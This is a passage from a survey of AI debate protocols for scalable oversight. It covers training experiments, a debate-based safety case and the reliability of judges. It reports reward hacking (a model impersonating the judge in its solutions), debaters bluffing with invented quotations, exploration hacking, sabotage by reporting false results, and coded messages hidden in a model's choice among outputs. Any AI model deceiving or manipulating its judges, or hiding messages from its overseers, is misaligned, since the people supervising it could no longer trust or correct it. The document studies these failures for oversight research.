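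If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most 1/*e*², or about 14%. Repeating the check lowers this further. In the evidence version, overturning the claim takes at least 4,913 wrong answers out of 970,299, so ε is about 0.5% and the person answers about 395 questions. FBS debate reaches the same confidence with 117 questions, because Bob samples only from the steps that Alice relies on.

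The gap can be much wider when subclaims matter unequally. In the dataset example, one wrong answer out of 100 overturns the claim, so ε must be below 1% and the verifier needs at least 200 questions. With the dual weights, about nine are enough. Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight.

*How to Avoid Debate* presents neither framework as a replacement for the other, since the single-prover protocol needs a complete description of the computation before it starts. In FBS debate, Alice can work out each split as she goes and writes out only the part that Bob's draws lead to. The paper's open problems include tasks that nobody knows how to describe in advance.

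The cryptographic proof also protects only against a prover with limited computing power. Another version in the paper works against any prover, but the number of questions grows with the number of stages in which new questions depend on earlier answers.

#### Whether human judgement is robust

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement when people provide the answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for stability. If a task isn't robust, the developer could rephrase each question, or ask several people and take the majority answer.

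This works against occasional random mistakes, but the definition allows Alice to choose which answers to falsify. Repetition therefore makes a chain less robust, just as voting made it less stable. With five people per question, she has to falsify only one answer in about 1.6 million, compared with one in 970,299 before. Like FBS debate, the protocol therefore helps with claims where many separate pieces of evidence point the same way and the vote isn't close. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work.

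#### Answers that follow a polynomial

The other condition applies only to the oracle, whose answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). Two different polynomials of degree *D* agree at no more than *D* points, so comparing them at one random point in a very large field will almost certainly reveal a difference.

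Alice commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes all her questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point *u*, Alice reveals *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and the verifier asks the oracle one question, *G*(*u*). If any of her recorded answers is wrong, *F*(*u*) will almost certainly differ from the oracle's reply. One question would be enough to check all 970,299 steps of the chain version.

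But *G*(*u*) is a field element computed from all the original questions together, and it is almost never one of them. A developer can use a standard method to extend a database of zeros and ones to such points, because every entry is available. A person can't judge a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, so human judgement seems unable to meet this condition, although it could help with the parts of a task that only involve looking things up. The paper presents the condition as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

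If a trained model replaces the person as judge, its code is available, so it doesn't have to be an oracle. Cryptographers can already prove that a neural network produced a given output, in some cases even for large language models. Such a proof would verify what the model answered, but not whether a person would agree.

#### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both conditions by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The signature covers both the question and the answer, and Alice can't forge it. She then proves cryptographically that she has a complete record with valid signatures that leads to her output. The verifier asks no questions, and the method works for both the chain and evidence versions.

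Their main subject is confidential data, such as medical records behind a fitness-for-work decision. They prove that for some computations, no protocol without signatures can both convince a verifier and keep the data hidden, even with a second debater; with signatures, a protocol can do both.

This could be practical when the oracle is a laboratory that signs its measurements or secure hardware that signs database lookups. It saves little work when the oracle is a person. Alice's predictions of human answers carry no signature, so somebody would have to answer and sign all 970,299 questions.

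## Training models to play these protocols

A winning honest strategy is of little use if models don't learn it in training. The theorems about prover-estimator debate describe which strategies training can settle on, and Li and colleagues expect that making honesty a dominant strategy would make training more stable. Neither shows that a language model will learn to play honestly. Several teams published experiments in 2026, but most used games much simpler than the protocols in the theorems.

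### Advice from the theorists

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that future protocols give the debaters different jobs and have them state their uncertainty explicitly, as prover-estimator debate does.

In their first preprint, they also recommended updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. If he lags behind, she earns rewards from errors he hasn't corrected yet, and training reinforces whatever she did to earn them. In the revised paper, they advise developers to use standard methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it is still unclear which methods converge when the players are language models.

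Small rewards for correct answers could also slow learning. In the evidence version of the running example, a correct first answer earns Alice 1/256, while the stake on the judge's question is 1. Suppose Bob gives the last subclaim a well-calibrated probability of 0.8 and Alice bets against it. Her reward from that bet averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.4. It then takes about 42,000 debates for the 1/256 to equal two standard errors of her average reward.

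A developer can remove the noise from the random draws by giving Alice the average reward, calculated from Bob's stated probabilities. The noise from the judge's question remains until Alice learns not to bet when she has no advantage.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first experiment of its kind. They took questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice split the claim into subclaims, Bob gave each one a probability, and Alice chose one to split further.

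Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged each final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. The two debaters learned in different ways:

- **Bob** received an update after every iteration. His penalty for each subclaim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is his probability and *y* is 1 if the judge considered the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score, and an accurate probability gives the lowest average penalty.
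- **Alice** received an update every fifth iteration through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. Her reward encouraged her to find subclaims where Bob was wrong and to reach correct final answers. A separate penalty discouraged her from moving far from the original model.

Neither debater learned much. Early in training, Bob stopped getting some of his worst Brier scores, but his scores kept fluctuating and his accuracy stayed near 0.6. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the subclaims were true. If 60% were, he could have matched it by always answering "true".

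Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou say Alice would probably have behaved much the same if its weights had been frozen.

Larger models, the three- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama, did no better. Bob's scores still fluctuated and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The eight-billion-parameter model used 200 GB of memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations.

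A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. Alice's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and her next one wasn't directly related to the first. Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though he could see the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way language models learn, and that the failures aren't a matter of scale. They think the original model's habits and the scarcity of rewards outweighed the incentives in the rules. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Alice was updated once every five iterations, so she received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and she was penalized for changing. The flat line shows that her training had barely started, so it can't show where more training would have led.

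The same evidence casts doubt on their statement that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited Bob's weaknesses. Alice hardly changed, so she can't have learned to exploit them much.

Guan and Hou also list limits that weaken the structural claim. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they constructed no arguments with hidden flaws. They acknowledge that they saw only a failure to learn in settings without an adversary, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. They give no accuracy figures for the final answers and no results for their two comparison methods, a single model and ordinary recursive debate. Readers therefore can't tell whether the prover-estimator rules did worse than either one.

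The game also differed from the protocol in the theorems. Guan and Hou describe no bets on whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. Bob learned from the judge's labels for the subclaims, whereas in the protocol he loses whatever Alice earns and the judge decides only one subclaim per debate. The judges were also much stronger than the debaters, although debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

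Even so, the failures suggest what a developer should get right before starting reinforcement learning. Guan and Hou propose roughly this order for another attempt:

1. Begin with final subclaims that a program can check, such as whether the passage contains a certain quotation, and continue only once the verdicts are stable.
2. Collect splits from the untrained model and keep the ones whose subclaims bear on the original claim.
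3. Train Bob alone on these subclaims until his probabilities are well calibrated on new ones.
4. Keep Bob fixed and restrict Alice to a few types of subclaim, to see whether this makes her learning more stable.
5. Train both debaters together, with many updates of Bob for each update of Alice.
6. Test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after all this works.

### Reinforcement learning with a single critique

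Training has worked better on a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict provides the reward. Alice solved competition maths problems, and Bob wrote a critique of each solution. The judge read both, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

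This experiment uses plain debate. The debaters don't split claims into subclaims, question copies of each other or state probabilities, so the experiment tests none of the three protocols.

A single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

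Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge had no critique and at 74.7% when it had Bob's critiques. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap.

The difference was larger after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

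With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That matters for tasks without known answers, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Alice's answers became more accurate, but Bob's critiques didn't become more honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end he rarely did. Some of his objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he ended up behaving the same way with or without that instruction, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer.

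Bob could also win by writing more, because the judge was biased towards long texts. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They mention a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, even as the accuracy of the solutions rose.

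This trick wouldn't work in prover-estimator debate, where Bob states only probabilities. But Alice writes the passage that the judge reads at the end, so the judge's biases would still matter.

#### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that had to answer in fewer than 50 words, without reasoning first. Bob now relied mostly on bluffs, either inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge often believed these bluffs.

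Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy held up best when Alice could rebut the critique, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, Alice was almost as accurate under this judge as she was under the standard judge without one. Her rebuttals were poorly argued and full of bold text, capitals and accusations against Bob, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

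#### Knowing the answer without being able to convince the judge

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they rewarded him for labelling them correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right label. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

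The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming the judge answers the last small question correctly. In this game, however, the judge has to decide the whole problem. If Bob shows that one step is wrong, Alice's final answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

The game would be closer to doubly-efficient debate if Bob named one line and the judge decided only whether that line follows. Alice would then have to write out every step, which might make her worse at the task. When the researchers had her write solutions in short numbered steps, without Bob, her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary game without him and then fell quickly.

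### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training two debaters is expensive, so a developer may want to know beforehand whether a set of rules is promising. In a 2026 post, Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs experiments on debate, imitated training without changing any model's weights. It used best-of-*n* selection, in which a model makes *n* attempts and the highest-scoring one counts as its move.

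The test covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 responses and cost about $500. A smaller open model acted as judge and gave the probability that each solution was correct.

The researchers could then strengthen each side separately. For Bob, they chose the critique that lowered the judge's probability the most. For Alice, they chose the solution that kept the highest probability after Bob's critiques. Like the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, this one used plain debate without subclaims.

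When the judge saw only Alice's solutions, stronger selection sometimes made her more persuasive but less accurate, as it did on the programming problems. On the visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique countered the harmful effect on the programming and proof problems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs.

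Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary critique from a model with suitable instructions, and the difference was not significant. The result was similar with other debaters and judges, and on a second set of randomly selected problems.

The results behind that average varied between problems. On several programming problems, stronger selection favoured critiques with a numerical counterexample, and accuracy improved. On one problem where Bob couldn't find a counterexample, stronger selection reduced accuracy.

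Even the critique presented as a success in the post contains an error. The problem is to find how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, Alice's formula gives 6. Bob says the answer should be 4, and the judge gives Alice's solution almost no chance of being right. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes two steps to visit one neighbour and return, then three more on average to reach the other. Bob is right that the formula fails, but his supporting calculation is also wrong, and checking only whether the judge's verdict is correct would not reveal that error.

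#### Whether Bob needs training

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice, because debates against a fixed critic did no better in their preliminary experiments than training without one.

The two results may be compatible. Best-of-*n* selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't reveal a habit that fools the same critic on thousands of problems. Reinforcement learning can teach Alice such a habit, and Bob can respond to it if he keeps learning too. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and says its selection may also have been too weak to show the value of a better critic. Its debaters also had no hidden reasoning, so Bob often raised several false objections before he found a real one.

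According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's probability over many ordinary critiques improved the results substantially, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings. A developer who can generate ten critiques per solution might therefore do better to average over all ten than to pick the most damaging one.

### What a safety case would require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm where people use it. The sketch assumes that the developer uses prover-estimator debate.

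In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. It might sabotage the work by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
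4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first part requires the most from training. The developer must show that efficient models with the right strategies exist, that training has stopped producing improvements, and that the result is close to the best possible play. A model could stop improving because small changes no longer help, even though a very different strategy would score higher.

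Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might know a strong objection but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. The developer would need evidence that neither debater is giving up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, and they call the lack of a method a major gap in their argument.

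The second part requires that judges make no large systematic errors and that small errors don't overturn the arguments. Words must also keep the same meaning across subclaims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't enforce this, so Buhl and colleagues hope to combine it with features of cross-examination.

The third part requires training to continue while the agent works. The developer holds debates about the agent's answers and actions and regularly updates the agent with the same rewards as before. Otherwise the agent could behave well in training and differently afterwards.

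| Condition in the sketch | What the 2026 experiments add |
|---|---|
| Efficient models with the right strategies exist | Nothing beyond the theorem |
| Training has stopped producing improvements | Signs of this in plain debate; too little training in Guan and Hou's experiment |
| The result is close to the best possible play | No direct test |
| Neither debater avoids rewarding strategies | A mild test with misleading instructions |
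| Judges make no large systematic errors | Debaters exploited biases towards length and emphatic language |
| Small errors don't overturn arguments | No test |
| Training continues during use | No test |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) trained no debaters for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They studied judge accuracy, and describe the study as testing only one prerequisite for this safety case.

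Kenton and colleagues measured the debaters' progress by playing earlier and later versions against each other. Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25% of training, and Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. But both players came from the same training run, so these matches couldn't reveal a strong strategy that neither had tried.

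In the test with misleading instructions, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Alice still tried correct answers and learned from the rewards, whereas a model hacking its exploration would avoid trying them.

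Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping Alice fixed after training and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They also suggest using best-of-*n* selection with a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could find. The tree of solutions and critiques that Arcadia Alignment built could be adapted for this, but at $500 per problem, a developer could afford it only for a small sample.

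## Choosing and testing the judge

Every protocol described so far ends with a small question for the judge. The theorems allow for random disagreement between people but otherwise assume the judge's answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, training rewards the wrong debater, however well the rest of the protocol works. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes.

### Random and systematic errors

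Suppose a judge gets 10% of final steps wrong. If the errors are random, having it judge each step five times and taking the majority answer brings the error rate below 1%. A developer may not need to do that, since Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training. But if the judge always gets the same 10% of steps wrong, repeating the judgment doesn't help.

Debaters can also learn which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a claim needs support from 50 of 99 papers, and only 49 support it. The judge mistakes 17 of the other 50 for supporting papers, perhaps because their abstracts overstate their results. Alice lists the 49 and these 17, and wins every debate about the claim even though it is false. In the three-level evidence version, she can do this if the judge is wrong about only 4,913 of the 970,299 final steps, as long as the errors are in the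 right places. So a judge who is right 99.5% of the time can still leave Alice with a false argument that nobody can defeat.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research under optimisation pressure, their mistakes become concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge can therefore have a much higher error rate on the questions that trained debaters choose than it had before the debaters were trained.

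### Letting Bob overrule some answers

Irving proposes a partial remedy in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob then gets an extra power, which the post calls Bob rejection:

1. Bob chooses a classifier *R* that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them: P[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.
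2. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Bob marks the questions that the judge gets wrong if he is honest, and the ones that hurt Alice most if he is dishonest. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds no matter which ε fraction of the questions is answered wrongly.

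In the evidence version, suppose μ gives every final step the same weight. With ε at 0.4%, Bob can overrule 3,881 answers, which isn't enough to overturn a true claim. With ε at 1%, he can overrule 9,702, which is enough. If all 99 subclaims held at every level and only 50 were needed, he would have to overrule 125,000 answers, or about 13%, whereas in a chain he needs to overrule only one.

Choosing μ is harder. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that almost all fall within the fraction the judge gets wrong. It could also be the distribution of questions that come up in the debates themselves. A developer can observe that distribution, but still has to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of those questions.

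A commenter on the post also argued that if μ covers questions of every kind, those relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of it, so Bob could mark all of them and defeat any claim that Alice can't prove without the judge. This assumes that Bob chooses *R* after seeing the claim, as he does in the procedure Irving describes.

That procedure borrows from cross-examination, because *R* is far too large to write down. A copy of Bob, called Cliff, reads only the original question. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject it. The developer also tests Cliff on random questions from μ, to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which questions he distrusts. That could be very hard, and Irving wasn't sure how to let him do it gradually.

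Another commenter asked how anyone could set ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare the judge with a more expensive one, such as a team of experts with more time. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by whether the system still makes progress and gives no evidence about how often the judge is wrong.

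### Information hidden in the choice of subclaims

Even a judge who answers every question correctly sees only the questions the debaters choose. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider tasks where many outputs would earn about the same reward. A misaligned system can choose among them to serve a second goal or to leave a coded message for later. For example, its advice on which experiments to run could be sound, yet consistently leave out problems the researchers have overlooked.

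Pfau and Irving discuss outputs in general, and their point also applies to how Alice splits a claim. If she may list 99 subclaims in any order, the order alone can carry about 518 bits, enough for a message of roughly 65 characters. Software could sort the list, but she would still choose the wording and which subclaims to include.

The proposed solution is another game between Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a description of outputs that will count as bad, and Alice then writes an output. Bob wins only if Alice's output fits the description and he can write one that doesn't fit but scores about as well. Otherwise, Alice wins. Her best strategy is to choose at random among equally good outputs, so her choice can't carry a message.

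Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful output has a harmless one near it with a similar score. If so, at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless, though the argument again requires players with unlimited computing power. A commenter objected that Bob could also choose descriptions of harmless outputs, which would push even a well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones about half the time. The commenter preferred to penalise outputs that differ from what a person would have written. Defenders of the post replied that this penalty requires people who can do the task, and argued that most of Bob's descriptions would be unrelated to safety. The post reports no experiment.

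### People as judges

The 2026 studies of judges mostly use free-form debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides the whole question. They test whether judges can pick the right side, but not what happens when debaters split claims, question copies of each other or state probabilities.

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 often compared debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from one adviser and no opponent. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

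Carro and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of a debate from what the judge already believed. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

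People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = .028), and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who heard a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce a final gap of nine points or more about one time in four. The study is good evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction after reading a debate, but weaker evidence that they ended up more accurate than people who heard one adviser.

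A judge who is right 57.6% of the time also gives a very noisy reward. If judges made independent mistakes, it would take a majority vote of about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. People who share a false belief don't make independent mistakes, so the real number could be much higher, or no number might be enough.

Small groups did help in this study. Majority votes rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more accurate than the rest. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

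#### Judges under manipulation

The debaters in that study weren't trying to exploit particular weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side does. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one debater accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

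- anchoring the judge on information given early in the debate
- using logical fallacies, such as straw men and false dilemmas
- adding jargon that contributed nothing
- making the arguments longer

The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a $0.50 bonus if they identified the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. A judge who would otherwise choose each side half the time would choose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so it is unclear which method caused the shift.

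Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations already known to sway a model judge, and unfiltered ones might have less effect. But a trained debater could practise on the same judges for thousands of debates. Protocols that end with one short passage leave less room for such manipulation, though this experiment doesn't show how much less.

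### Language models as judges

A developer who needs millions of verdicts will probably use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges of their debates, and the results varied widely. With no false beliefs added to the instructions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a change that was not quite significant (p = .068), and it also fell when there was only one adviser. The score of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

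When the instructions gave half the judges a false belief, debate significantly improved the judgments of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not those of GPT-5.2. The paper's title is therefore too strong in saying that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments, and a developer has to test each model separately. Many of these models also already knew most of the answers, which left debate little to add.

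Several copies of one model make a poor jury. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted members gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but these judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause.

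#### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied what a weaker judge needs to benefit from a critic. In debate, Alice solved a problem, Bob said whether he agreed and why, and after further comments from both, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, only Alice commented. The original study used programming problems and visual puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), describes the same study and adds maths problems.

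Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of Alice's solutions were correct, a judge who accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
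| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

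In the original study, debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Because there were so few pairings, Elasky and colleagues only hypothesise that the judge has to be above a level of capability that depends on the task. More precisely, Bob has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check his objections instead of just summarising them.

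Consultancy is a weak baseline on the maths problems because Alice's defence of her own solution made every judge perform worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did as well with the solution alone as with debate. A developer who compared debate only with consultancy would pay to run a critic that didn't improve the judge's score.

Even the judges that improved may have relied on Bob too much. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 87.5% when Bob was right and 46.6% when he was wrong. Bob is probably wrong more often on hard problems, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting his verdict without checking it.

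A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, and debate makes verdicts more even. Elasky and colleagues replied that, by their calculation, this could account for only about one point of the 14-point gain on the programming problems. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on those problems and by about 11 on the puzzles. Bob was free to agree with Alice and had no reason to mislead anyone, so the commenter also objected that the set-up was a grader with extra help, not a debate between adversaries. This objection is harder to answer, and the results are therefore weak evidence of how a judge would perform when one side is trying to deceive it.

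This may also explain why removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference here, although a rebuttal helped the weaker judge in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. There, Bob had learned to bluff, so Alice had something to correct.

### Resolving disagreements instead of judging them

If weak judges struggle to choose between two experts, the experts could try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested such a procedure:

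1. Two models answer a question independently and explain their answers.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's explanation and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then writes a new explanation.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

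The study used about 620 multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two expert models was initially right. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many fields). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout. In double consultancy, the judge read separate arguments from both experts, who didn't respond to each other.

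The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over the two judges. The last column shows how often the better of the two experts was right by itself.

| Experts and questions | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 57 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| Same experts, SuperGPQA | 64 | 60 | 65 | 69 |
| Same experts, HLE | 57 | 40 | 38 | 64 |
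| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 56 | 58 | 76 | 65 |
| Same experts, SuperGPQA | 55 | 44 | 66 | 68 |
| Same experts, HLE | 53 | 37 | 61 | 61 |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy, 49.2% with debate and 19.6% without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and questions. Its advantage was largest for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

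The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no effect on this result. The experts ended in agreement 607 times, and the judge overruled them twice. Jiang and colleagues expected this because they aimed to make the outcome depend less on the judge. But a developer who knew which expert was better could have reached 64.6% without any discussion by always trusting that expert.

The procedure also assumes that both experts are honestly looking for the answer. Disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is, although Jiang and colleagues say the two are similarly vulnerable. In a debate, an honest opponent keeps arguing until the end, but here, once a liar persuades the other expert, the judge will almost certainly accept the result. Even without a liar, the experts sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Disagreement resolution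 looks useful for getting better answers from models that a developer trusts, but it isn't a replacement for debate as a check on models that may be deceptive.

### Checks before relying on a judge

Buhl and colleagues divide the problem into whether people answer the final questions well and whether the model that stands in for them gives the same answers they would. Both need testing, and the experiments above suggest how.

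1. Test the judge on the questions it will actually answer. For a recursive protocol, these are final subclaims, mixed with some whose answers the developer knows. If the judge gets 300 randomly chosen questions right in a row, its error rate on that kind of question is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.
2. Count the two kinds of mistake separately. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* suggests using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell true from false from how readily they say "true". Suppose one judge accepts 99% of true steps and 19% of false ones, while another accepts 81% of true steps and 1% of false ones. On an even mix, both are 90% accurate, but in a long series of FBS debates the second would almost certainly reject an honest Alice.
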